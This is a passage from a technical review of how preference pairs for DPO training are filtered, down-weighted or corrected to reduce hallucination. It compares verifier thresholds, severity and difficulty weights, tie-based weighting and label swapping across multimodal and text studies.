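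The gain stayed close to 10 points at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.90, but the four filtered runs used nearly the same data. The verifier gave very few intermediate scores, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.99 removed only 13 pairs. Lin takes the steady gain as a sign that the method does not depend on a finely tuned threshold, but it is weak evidence for that because the data barely changed.

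Varying retention is a harder test because it removes many more pairs, but the gain still stayed between 10.2 and 10.8 points as retention fell from 70% to 40%. The lower gain at a threshold of 0.99 is probably noise, because that run used a training set only two pairs different from the run at 0.90, and accuracy varied more between random seeds than between these two runs.

A threshold that works with one verifier may not work with another. At τ = 0.9, precision ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across the six combinations of model and verifier. For the combination of Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, just over half of the chosen responses that passed this apparently strict threshold were wrong. Developers can avoid setting a score cutoff by keeping a fixed share of pairs, such as the top 60%, but they still need to check a sample by hand.

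Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which could itself affect the results, so Lin ran separate comparisons in which every method trained on the same number of pairs. On MMMU, the chosen-score rule raised accuracy by 8.7 points and random selection raised it by 6.5, so most of that gain did not depend on which pairs the filter picked. The MathVista results are stronger evidence that the choice of pairs matters, since the chosen-score rule raised accuracy by 10 points, random selection raised it by 4, and the gap rule lowered it by 2.

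A two-sided rule did slightly worse than the chosen-score rule when both kept the same number of pairs. On 200 unseen MMMU questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.514 before training, 0.527 after training with the two-sided rule and 0.540 with the chosen-score rule, averaged over three runs. A condition on the rejected response excludes some pairs with high-scoring chosen responses, so to keep the same number of pairs, the developer has to add pairs whose chosen responses score lower. However, the difference in accuracy is fewer than three questions, which is too small to show which rule is better.

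Both the choice of questions and the accuracy of the labels mattered. When Lin used the true answers to order all the pairs correctly, accuracy on the unseen questions was 0.512, no better than before training. Accuracy was 0.548 when Lin did this only for questions that had passed the chosen-score filter. The filter had apparently also selected questions that were more useful for training.

All of these results measure accuracy on visual questions with definite answers. Lin did not measure hallucination rate, and a response can reach the right answer while describing things that are not in the image. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which rule finds correct chosen responses, but only indirect evidence about hallucination.

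### When the rejected response matters

Research on general preference data also suggests prioritizing the quality of the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this quality limits what DPO can achieve. In the special case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, ideal training produces a model that generates responses with the same probabilities as the source of the chosen ones, so the model cannot be better than that source.

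*AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps but different levels of quality. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more for quality gave overall results 9.35 points better than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. The tests covered instruction following and reasoning, so this too is indirect evidence about hallucination.

But the chosen and rejected responses need some gap between their scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 samples for each prompt and built pairs from different points in the range of scores. Models improved as the chosen response's score rose, as long as the rejected response scored much lower. When the two scores were close, the models struggled to learn the difference.

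A tie is the extreme case, and coarse verifiers produce many of them. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, used the caption measure CHAIR to build pairs, a method they call CHAIR-DPO. The model generates two responses to each prompt about an image, and an object detector lists what the image contains. The score of a response is

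CHAIR = (mentions of objects that are not in the image) / (mentions of all objects)

In each pair, the response with the lower score is chosen. Two responses that mention only objects in the image both score 0, so choosing between them would be random. Compagnoni and colleagues therefore dropped every pair with equal scores. This removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model.

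On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, 35.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained at least one hallucinated object before training. With β = 0.2, training on all the pairs reduced this to 17.2%, and training on the filtered pairs reduced it to 14.7%. The filter lowered the rate in all six combinations of two models and three values of β. On other benchmarks, it sometimes made no difference or made results slightly worse. With β = 0.5, for instance, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated objects in 19.7% of descriptions on Object HalBench without the filter and 20.1% with it.

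Training worked even though most of the labels were random. Random labels push the model in opposite directions equally often, so their effects largely cancel out and leave some noise. This would explain why filtering out the ties brought only a modest further reduction, though it also made training much faster. A verifier's systematic errors, such as a bias towards confident answers, would not cancel out.

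Compagnoni and colleagues accept any gap above zero and did not test whether a wider minimum gap would help, so the success of their filter does not contradict Lin's finding. Their rule also does not check whether the chosen response contains invented objects. If one description invents two of its eight objects (0.25) and the other invents three of nine (0.33), the first becomes the chosen response.

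Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, designed a filter to prevent this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier to estimate the probability that a response contains any hallucination. Its inputs are the image, the question, the correct answer and the response, so the method only works for prompts that come with a correct answer.

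DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, labelled the classifier's 8,400 training examples. It cannot process images, so it worked from the correct answer and a list of the objects in each image. On new examples, the classifier's labels matched DeepSeek-V3's 90% of the time, though its accuracy may differ because DeepSeek-V3's labels could be wrong.

LLaVA-1.5-7B generated five responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest hallucination probability became the chosen response if that probability was below 0.5, and the one with the highest became the rejected response if its probability was at least 0.5. Under this mixed-prompt rule, Yu and colleagues dropped any prompt that did not yield both a chosen and a rejected response.

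On Object HalBench, the model mentioned a hallucinated object in 19.00% of its descriptions after training without the filter and in 13.67% after training with it. The unfiltered dataset was almost twice as large, but the extra pairs increased hallucination.

The difference was larger on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, with answers graded by GPT-4. The hallucination rate was 0.65 without the filter and 0.34 with it. The rate had been 0.50 after the first round of training, so a second round on unfiltered pairs made the model worse on this test, even though the same round reduced its object hallucinations from 48.67% to 19.00%.

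Yu and colleagues removed the all-clean and all-hallucinated prompts together, so it is unclear which kind was harming the model. Prompts with only hallucinated samples put false statements into the chosen responses, while prompts with only clean samples train the model to give a sound response less often. Dropping pairs can also discard useful data, and *DA-DPO* (2026) reports better results from down-weighting easy pairs than from removing them.

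### How strictness can reward saying less

Filtering in CHAIR-DPO also lowered content coverage in all six comparisons on AMBER, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Coverage here is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with β = 0.2, it was 51.7% before training, 48.4% after training without the filter and 46.6% after training with it. CHAIR, like factual precision, does not penalise omissions.

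The same problem affects text, and a stricter test makes it worse. Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance of flagging each claim, independently of the others, and the filter keeps only summaries with no flagged claims. A summary with 5 claims passes 59% of the time, while one with 20 claims passes 12%. The chosen responses will therefore tend to be short, and DPO can teach the model to say less.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, developed a method called VERI-DPO to counter this. The task was to summarise a patient's hospital stay from the medical record. For each of 72 patients they created 30 prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight summaries for each prompt. A verifier, fine-tuned on clinicians' labels, compared every claim with the record and labelled it supported, contradicted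 or not addressed. (Liu and colleagues call contradicted claims "Not Supported".)

The verifier's individual flags were unreliable. Even when it labelled a claim contradicted by a clear margin, it was right only about 29% of the time. That is still better than the 8% expected from flagging claims at random, and a summary with many flags is more likely to be faulty than one with few. Liu and colleagues therefore scored whole summaries:

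U = A − 3B − 0.5N + 0.25 × min(n, 12) − 2dn − 2m

- A, B and N are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and n is their total.
- The term with min(n, 12) rewards each claim up to the twelfth, so a very short summary scores poorly.
- d is the fraction of the summary that is repeated, and m counts remarks about the writing task instead of the patient.

Suppose a summary has 12 supported claims, 1 contradicted and 2 unaddressed, with no repetition or stray remarks. Its score is 12 − 3 − 1 + 3 = 11. A shorter summary with 4 supported claims and no errors scores 4 + 1 = 5. The fuller summary therefore ranks higher, although it would rank lower if only the share of contradicted claims counted.

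A pair also had to meet four conditions:

1. The chosen summary's score is at least 2 points higher than the rejected summary's.
2. The two summaries differ by no more than six claims.
3. The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled contradicted, and at most one of those by a clear margin.
4. The rejected summary has at least one claim labelled contradicted by a clear margin.

The two summaries in the example differ by 11 claims, so they could not form a pair. Of the 2,160 prompts, 1,513 produced a pair. The chosen summaries averaged 0.5 claims labelled contradicted, and the rejected ones averaged 4.8. The chosen summaries were slightly longer on average, so the pairs did not train the model to prefer shorter summaries.

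Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on 120 prompts from 20 other patients. The share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when judged by the verifier that had selected the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when judged by GPT-4o, which had no part in the selection. The two judges were given different evidence, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the much larger reduction under the verifier suggests that the model had partly learned to satisfy that particular verifier.

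The improvement did not come from saying less, since the number of supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6 by GPT-4o's count, and the summaries grew by about 300 characters. Two researchers who had experience with medical summaries but were not practising clinicians compared 50 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written them. In their 100 judgments, they preferred the trained model's summary for factual accuracy 56 times and the original model's 18 times.

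The gain was far smaller on a newer set of records from 1,000 patients. GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.17% to 10.22%, and the number of claims per summary barely changed.

Liu and colleagues tested which conditions mattered by building other sets of pairs from the same 1,513 prompts. They trained three models on each set, using different random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

| Training pairs | Contradicted claims, selecting verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Repetition |
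|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| Random pairs | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| No controls on coverage, length or repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| No conditions on individual flagged claims (3 and 4) | 2.0% | 7.1% | 13.9 | 0.008 |

Without the controls on coverage, length and repetition, the pairs scored better on the verifier used to select them, as the difference in flagged claims between rejected and chosen summaries grew from 4.3 to 4.8. But the chosen summaries averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the trained models repeated themselves more and made fewer supported claims. GPT-4o also labeled a larger share of their claims as contradicted. A developer who relied on the selecting verifier would have missed most of this, because the rate it measured rose only from 1.3% to 1.6%.

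The conditions on individual flagged claims are the strictest part of the method, and they had no clear benefit. Removing them slightly raised the rate measured by the selecting verifier, but GPT-4o's evaluation showed no significant difference in contradicted claims and more supported ones. The lack of a clear benefit is unsurprising, since most of the verifier's individual flags were wrong.

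## When is it better to down-weight a pair than to drop it?

A filter gives each pair either its full influence on training or none, and a weight allows anything in between. The weighted DPO loss multiplies a pair's ordinary loss by a number w:

Loss = −w log σ(βΔ)

The factor wβσ(−βΔ) now scales the pair's update, so w = 0.5 moves the model half as far as ordinary DPO would. Filtering is the special case where w is always 0 or 1.

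Whether to down-weight a pair or drop it depends first on how often the labels are right. Suppose 100 pairs have the same doubtful score, and 60 have correct labels while 40 have reversed ones. If every update is the same size, the reversed pairs cancel 40 of the correct ones, leaving a net push in the right direction equal to 20 correct pairs. A weight of 0.3 keeps some of that push, while dropping the group loses all of it. If only 40 labels are correct and 60 are reversed, the net push is in the wrong direction, so dropping the group is better than giving it any positive weight. Lin's general rule is that when a share ρ of otherwise identical pairs is reversed, the average update is 1 − 2ρ times what it would be with correct labels.

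Real pairs are not identical, and the rule doesn't cover pairs in which both responses are wrong or correct pairs that the model has little left to learn from. Researchers have tried weights based on several different measures. They have also put the weights in different places in the formula, which changes what the weights do.

### Confidence and contrast

The most direct weight is the verifier's own score. Lin tested weighting each pair by s(c), the score of its chosen response, divided by the sum of these scores in the batch (the small group of pairs used in one training step). A pair that scores 0.9 then counts three times as much as one that scores 0.3. Dividing by the sum stops low scores from shrinking the whole update, but it also makes each weight relative to the other pairs in the batch. If every chosen response in a batch scores 0.2, the pairs count as much as if they had all scored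 0.9, whereas a threshold above 0.2 would drop them all. On unseen MMMU questions, accuracy was 0.524 with these weights, 0.505 with ordinary DPO and 0.514 before training.

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) weighted pairs by how clearly the two responses differ. A language model gave each pair a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Pairs whose responses said nearly the same thing got 1. Pairs got 3 if, for example, the chosen response correctly noted that the picture contained no high heels and the rejected one assumed that it did.

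The results were mixed. One test uses questions that treat absent objects as present, such as asking the colour of a chair that is not there. With weighting, all three models rejected the false premise more often, by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. The share of image descriptions containing an invented object fell from 23.4% to 19.4% with Qwen2-VL-7B, but rose from 12.0% to 14.8% with LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA's accuracy at confirming objects that were present also fell, from 87.4% to 84.3%. A likely reason is that many of the clearest pairs train the model to deny that something is there, and tripling their weight strengthens that tendency.

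### Severity of the error

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, argue that inventing an object matters more than getting its colour wrong. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4V rate errors sentence by sentence as minor (1), moderate (2) or major (3), and trained a detector on the ratings. The severity of a rejected response, S, is the average over all its sentences, with 0 for sentences that have no error. Their method, HSA-DPO, multiplies only the rejected response's part of the preference gap:

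Loss = −log σ(β{log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − S log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)]})

At the start of training, S scales how hard the update pushes the rejected response down and leaves the push on the chosen response unchanged. A five-sentence response with one major error has S = 3/5 = 0.6, so the update pushes it down less than ordinary DPO would. Severe errors count for more than mild ones, but many rejected responses may count for less than they would without the weighting.

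HSA-DPO reduced the hallucination rate by 36.1% on AMBER and 76.3% on Object HalBench relative to the untrained model, but those reductions include whatever ordinary DPO would have achieved on the same pairs. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) compared the two methods on 8,386 pairs released by the HSA-DPO team. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.00% to 37.67% with ordinary DPO and to 38.00% with HSA-DPO. On AMBER, the rates were 25.2% and 25.1%, respectively. These are single runs on one model, but they give no sign that HSA-DPO's severity weight helped.

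A more elaborate severity score did slightly better. In HD-DPO, Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, multiply two numbers for each hallucinated sentence:

- The self-check score depends on whether the model being trained can recognise the error. It is 0.5 if the model spots the error unaided, 1 if it needs to see GPT-4V's explanation first, and 1.5 if it still misses the error.
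- The count score is 1 for one type of error, plus 0.5 for each further type. If one of the errors concerns an object itself, the score is multiplied by 1.2.

A wrong colour that the model detects at once therefore scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An invented dog in an impossible position, which the model fails to detect both times, scores 1.5 × (1.5 × 1.2) = 2.7. The response's severity is the average over its hallucinated sentences, with longer sentences counting for more. Unlike in HSA-DPO, sentences without errors do not lower the score. This score replaces S in the same loss.

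Before training, 47.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions on a captioning test contained an invented object. Ordinary DPO on the same images reduced that to 5.6%, and adding the severity weight reduced it to 4.5%, so almost all of the improvement came from DPO. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 0.58 before training, 0.49 after ordinary DPO, and 0.44 with the weight added. The weight accounted for just over a third of that improvement, or about five of the 96 questions. The self-check may explain why this score did better than HSA-DPO's, because it gives extra weight to errors the model cannot yet detect, which makes the score closer to a measure of difficulty.

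### Difficulty of the pair

*DA-DPO* starts from the observation that models quickly learn pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart, and go on fitting them at the expense of subtler ones. It estimates how easy a pair is from two gaps between the chosen and rejected responses: the gap in CLIP's image-text similarity and the gap in the log-probability that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns to them. Each gap becomes a number between 0 and 1 according to where it falls in the dataset. The method averages the two, trusting more whichever model agrees with the labels more often, and adds 1. The result, k, runs from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, and it goes inside the logistic function:

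Loss = −log σ(kβΔ)

Giving easy pairs a larger k makes them count for more at first and much less once the model has learned them. The update factor is now kβσ(−kβΔ), so at the start of training the easiest pairs get twice the update of the hardest ones, but their updates shrink faster as Δ grows. With β = 0.2, the value in the experiments, the formula implies that the hardest pairs get the larger update once Δ passes about 4.4. At Δ = 10 the factor is 0.007 for the easiest pairs and 0.024 for the hardest.

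With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 36.4% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination before training, 35.7% after ordinary DPO and 28.0% after DA-DPO. Some of that gain may come from a higher β overall rather than from adjusting for difficulty. Because k averages about 1.5, DA-DPO raises β for the typical pair, which keeps the model closer to the reference model. Running ordinary DPO at β = 0.3 would show how much this matters.

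There is some direct evidence that models learn less from easy pairs. The researchers divided the data into quarters by CLIP gap and ran ordinary DPO on each quarter. After training on the quarter with the narrowest gaps, 41.3% of Object HalBench descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 52.7% for the quarter with the widest gaps and 54.7% before training. When they sorted pairs by LLaVA's gap instead, there was no clear trend, and the narrowest quarter gave the worst result of the four on AMBER. The researchers suspect that in some of the hardest pairs, the rejected response is actually right. *DA-DPO* and Khayatan and colleagues weight pairs in nearly opposite directions, and either choice could be right for its own data, because two responses can be close when they differ in one important detail or when they mean the same thing.

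### The probability of a tie

Yu and colleagues computed each pair's weight from the model being trained instead of from a separate score. They used the reward margin m = βΔ, which measures how strongly the model already favors the labelled response. A large positive margin means that the model has learned the pair, while a large negative one means that the pair is either very hard or mislabelled. They aimed to give both kinds less weight than pairs with margins near zero, where the model favors neither response strongly.

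Their weight comes from the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows a comparison to end in a tie:

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) / [(1 + νe^m)(1 + νe^(−m))]

w = P(tie) + 2/(ν + 1)

The constant ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1, ties are impossible and w is always 1, which gives ordinary DPO. Yu and colleagues set ν = 3, so the second term is 0.5. At m = 0, the probability of a tie is 8/(4 × 4) = 0.5, and the weight is 1.0. At m = 2, the probability is 8/(23.17 × 1.41), or about 0.25, and the weight is about 0.75. As the margin grows in either direction, the probability of a tie approaches zero and the weight falls toward 0.5, but never below it.

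The table below multiplies this weight by σ(−m), the part of DPO's update factor that already depends on the margin.

| Reward margin m | Weight w | σ(−m) in ordinary DPO | w × σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.52 | 0.993 | 0.514 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.881 | 0.657 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Most of the change is in the top rows. For pairs that the model has already learned, DPO's own factor is close to zero, so the weight has little left to reduce. When the model strongly favors the rejected response, ordinary DPO gives the pair about twice the update it would give if the model favored neither response, and the weight removes that difference. This offers some protection against pairs with reversed labels, but correct labels lose the same share of their influence when the model strongly favors a hallucinated response.

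In the ablation, the weight reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 13.67% to 12.33%. The benchmark has 300 images, so the difference is four descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 0.34 to 0.30, which is also about four answers. Both improvements are small enough to be due to chance.

### Closeness to correct, and uncertainty

*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) deals with mathematics, where a rejected solution can be almost right. Its program, MathVerifier, checks a solution for six kinds of error, including contradictions between steps and a wrong final answer, and combines the results into a wrongness score. From about 600,000 solutions, Lu, Zhu and Yu built roughly 10,000 pairs whose rejected solution scored between 0.3 and 0.7. One such solution correctly works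 out a discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the old price of $12 to get the change.

They then weighted the pairs, starting from a raw weight:

raw weight = wrongness + (1 − confidence) + perplexity/100

Confidence is how probable the model finds the final answer, and perplexity measures how unexpected it finds the whole solution. The final weight is

w = 1 + 0.3 × (raw weight / batch average − 1)

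with limits of 0.5 and 2.0. A pair with twice the average raw weight gets only 1.3. Even a raw weight of zero would give 0.7, so the lower limit never applies. Closeness to correct affects training through the selection of pairs, because within the selected range the weight actually rises with wrongness.

The full method raised accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.0 points over DPO on randomly chosen pairs, for three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Lu and colleagues changed the selection and the weights together, but the weights are nearly equal, so selection probably accounts for most of the gain. The study did not measure hallucination.

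In TUR-DPO, the weight falls when the verification itself looks unreliable. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, break each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them, and repeat this three times. A response's uncertainty is high if the three graphs differ, or if the verifier's probabilities that the claims are correct lie near 50%. The weight is

w = 1.2 / (1 + u)

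where u is the average uncertainty of the two responses, and w must stay between 0.05 and 1. A pair with u = 0.2 or less keeps its full weight, and one with u = 1.4 gets half. The weight cannot catch a verifier that is confidently wrong, because such a verifier looks certain.

TUR-DPO also adds a reward for well-supported, well-structured answers to the loss. The full method raised accuracy on open questions from 41.8% with ordinary DPO to 45.1%. Accuracy fell to 43.4% without the weight, which suggests that the weight matters, but the weight without the reward reached only 42.1%. The pattern was the same on school mathematics problems. The full method also held up better against bad labels. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 62.8% to 55.9%, while ordinary DPO's fell from 58.7% to 47.6%. However, this test did not separate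 the effect of the weight from that of the reward, and random reversals are easier to withstand than a verifier's systematic errors.

### Margins that act as weights

Some methods subtract a margin M from the preference gap instead of multiplying the loss:

Loss = −log σ(β(Δ − M))

Because M is a constant, it changes only the size of a pair's update, through the factor βσ(−β(Δ − M)), and not its direction. M is therefore another kind of weight, though it is usually described as requiring the model to prefer the chosen response by M more before the loss becomes small.

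How much a margin changes the size of the factor depends on β. The figures here are the author's own calculations from the formula, with β = 0.1. A margin of 0.5 has almost no effect. It raises the factor at the start of training from 0.0500 to 0.0512, and the increase at any later point is at most about 5%. A margin of 100 keeps the factor close to its maximum of 0.1 until Δ approaches 100. At Δ = 50 the factor is still 0.099, about 150 times its value in ordinary DPO, so the pair can keep driving updates long after the model has learned it.

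F-DPO and the judged-repair method in *Beyond Seeing*, both covered in the next section, use such margins. In *Beyond Seeing*, the margin is at most 0.5 and β = 0.1, so the margin can explain very little of the difference from ordinary DPO. Subtracting 0.5 after multiplying by β instead has the same effect as a margin of 5 inside the brackets, and can increase the update by up to 65%.

The reward in TUR-DPO enters the loss in a similar way but with the opposite sign:

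Loss = −w log σ(βΔ + R)

R is positive when the reward favours the chosen response. At the start of training, R = 1 reduces σ(−βΔ − R) from 0.5 to 0.27, while R = −1 raises it to 0.73. As printed, the formula therefore gives pairs where the reward contradicts the label nearly three times the update of pairs where it agrees. That is a strange choice if the aim is to learn less from faulty labels, and the uncertainty weight does not correct it when the verifier's uncertainty is low.

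### Soft weights against hard filters

Two studies compare down-weighting with dropping and seem to disagree. *DA-DPO* removed the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs and ran ordinary DPO on the rest. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE tests whether the model can tell if a given object is in the picture, while GQA and SEED-Bench test general understanding of images.

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object, Object HalBench | POPE (F1) | GQA | SEED-Bench |
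|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 43.3% | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Easiest 10% dropped | 39.0% | 84.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Easiest 25% dropped | 38.3% | 84.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 50% dropped | 42.7% | 85.5 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| *DA-DPO* | 37.7% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

DA-DPO has the best result of the trained models in every column, with a large advantage in general understanding. Its advantage on invented objects is doubtful because the paper's main results give its Object HalBench rate as 39.7%, not 37.7%, and dropping 10% or 25% of the pairs did slightly better than 39.7%.

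The researchers attribute the damage from filtering to the loss of useful data along with the uninformative pairs, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, the damage should grow as the filter removes more. However, accuracy on SEED-Bench was lowest when the filter removed only 10%, and accuracy on GQA was highest when it removed half.

Lin found the opposite ranking. On 200 unseen MMMU questions, hard filtering with the chosen-score rule reached an accuracy of 0.540, compared with 0.524 for confidence weighting and 0.520 for noise-robust DPO. Even plain fine-tuning only on the chosen responses that passed the filter reached 0.531. These are averages over three runs, and filtering beat confidence weighting by about three questions, so the ranking is tentative.

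Noise-robust DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels is reversed and adjusts the loss to compensate. Lin tried shares from 10% to 40% and settled on 10%, which is close to the 12% of pairs that Lin measured as reversed in one of the MMMU training sets. In another 47% of the pairs in that set, both responses were wrong. Correcting for reversed labels doesn't address these pairs, but a filter on the chosen response can remove them.

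The two studies could both be right if their filters remove different things. The rejected responses in DA-DPO's data are faulty by design, since some came from prompts that weakened the influence of the image and others from a language model that inserted errors. A wide gap between the responses is therefore a good sign that the label is correct, and dropping those pairs loses a little useful training. Lin's filter mostly removed pairs whose chosen response was wrong, about 84 of 98 in the set examined earlier. Down-weighting those pairs would still train the model on false answers. By the break-even rule at the start of this section, down-weighting should work better for DA-DPO's pairs, and dropping should work better for Lin's.

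Other results from Lin only partly support this explanation. The gap rule's poor results agree with the evidence from DA-DPO that pairs with the widest gaps are the least useful. But wrong labels cannot be the only reason that hard filtering worked, because correcting the order of every pair without filtering left accuracy no better than before training. The filter must also have helped by choosing better questions, and many of these were probably easy ones, which DA-DPO would have down-weighted. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Lin tested accuracy and not hallucination. A proper test would compare dropping with down-weighting on one dataset, separately for its easy correct pairs and its wrong ones.

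Developers can drop some pairs and down-weight others. Yu and colleagues applied the tie-based weight only to pairs that had passed their mixed-prompt filter. The filter lowered the share of descriptions with invented objects by 5.3 percentage points, and the weight lowered it by a further 1.3. If a verifier can identify false chosen responses reasonably well, removing them first will likely help more than weighting the rest.

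## Can a bad example be corrected or replaced?

Dropping a flawed pair also discards its prompt, and the prompts a model answers worst may be the ones it most needs to learn from. A developer can keep the prompt by correcting the pair. The simplest correction is to swap the labels, which needs no new text. If neither response is good enough to be chosen, the developer can substitute a trusted answer or have a model rewrite the chosen response.

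### Swapping the labels

F-DPO, the method that Chaduvula and colleagues proposed, labels each response as either factual or hallucinated. That gives four kinds of pair:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What F-DPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | Keeps the order and applies ordinary DPO |
| Factual | Hallucinated | Keeps the order and adds a margin |
| Hallucinated | Factual | Swaps the labels, then adds a margin |
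| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Keeps the order and applies ordinary DPO |

In the example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" becomes the chosen response and the confident answer naming Sydney becomes the rejected one. When both responses have the same label, the original preference is unchanged, so the model can still learn about clarity or completeness from it. The margin is 100 in the main experiments.

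Swapping depends more on the verifier's accuracy than dropping does, because if the verifier wrongly flags a pair as reversed, dropping it loses a good example, while swapping it creates a bad one. Suppose 70 of 100 flagged pairs really are reversed. Swapping all of them gives 70 correct pairs and 30 wrong ones, which has the net effect of 40 correct pairs if every update is the same size. Dropping them all contributes nothing to training. On this simple count, swapping is better whenever more than half of the flags are right.

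*Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea earlier to image captions. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote two captions for each image, one of them under settings that weakened the image's influence on each word. The method first labeled this caption as rejected. It then averaged CLIP's similarity scores over the sentences of each caption and swapped the labels if the rejected caption scored higher, however small the difference. CLIP is a weak basis for this decision because it did little better than guessing on the hardest type of error in the CLIP-DPO test. The way the captions were written was already evidence about which was better, so a swap based on a tiny difference may overturn a label that was probably right.

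To build their training data, Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label every response. The instructions were strict. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained any false or unverifiable statement, but also if it was vague or left out critical facts. A language model then rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while still sounding confident. The team merged these corrupted answers with the real data, balanced the groups and swapped the reversed pairs. The result was 45,000 pairs:

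- 15,000 with two factual responses
- 20,000 with a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one
- 10,000 with two hallucinated responses

These are the counts after swapping, so they do not show how many of the 20,000 pairs were originally reversed. How much swapping helps with another dataset will depend on how many reversed pairs that dataset contains.

The team tested swapping and the margin separately on five models. The table gives the hallucination rate on held-out prompts.

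| Model | Ordinary DPO | Swapping only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |

Swapping alone lowered the rate in all five models. In four of them, the margin alone lowered it more than swapping did, and combining the two lowered it most. In the fifth, Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone did slightly better than the combination. That difference is probably two answers, because every rate is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test set of about 500 answers.

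Chaduvula and colleagues take the success of the margin alone as a sign that it is robust to wrong labels. A more specific reason may be that their formula multiplies the margin by the difference between the two factuality labels, which is −1 for a reversed pair that has not been swapped. This flips the margin's sign, so the loss becomes −log σ(β(Δ + 100)). With β = 0.1, the pair's update factor at the start of training is about 0.000005 instead of 0.05, so the pair has almost no effect. If the team applied the formula as printed, "margin only" effectively drops the reversed pairs and strengthens the correctly ordered ones.

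On that reading, the last two columns compare dropping reversed pairs with correcting them by swapping. Swapping was better in all five models, and for Qwen2.5-14B it lowered the rate from 0.032 to 0.008. This is good evidence for swapping when the labels are reliable enough, although swapping also increases the number of pairs that carry the margin.

It is less clear whether to remove pairs in which both responses are hallucinated. When Chaduvula and colleagues removed all 10,000 of these pairs from F-DPO's training data, the hallucination rate rose in three models and fell in two. For Qwen2.5-14B it rose from 0.008 to 0.024, and for Qwen2-7B it fell from 0.082 to 0.062. They conclude that keeping the pairs works better, because the pairs still carry information about other qualities. But the average factuality score was higher without them in four of the five models, including Qwen2.5-14B.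 Because the labelling was so strict, many of these responses may have been vague or incomplete without containing anything false.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the trained models, so some of the improvement could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. Chaduvula and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores correlated with human ratings on a sample of outputs (r = 0.8). This strong correlation does not rule out a bias towards models trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels. The correlation is also better evidence for the scoring than for the labelling, which used different and much stricter instructions. TruthfulQA is a more independent test because its answers are fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-14B picked the single correct answer 50.0% of the time before training and 58.5% after F-DPO, while ordinary DPO lowered its accuracy.

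### Substituting a trusted answer

Swapping helps only if one of the two responses is factual. If all of a model's samples for a prompt are poor, the filters described earlier would drop the prompt. *LoV3D* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt by making a trusted answer the chosen response.

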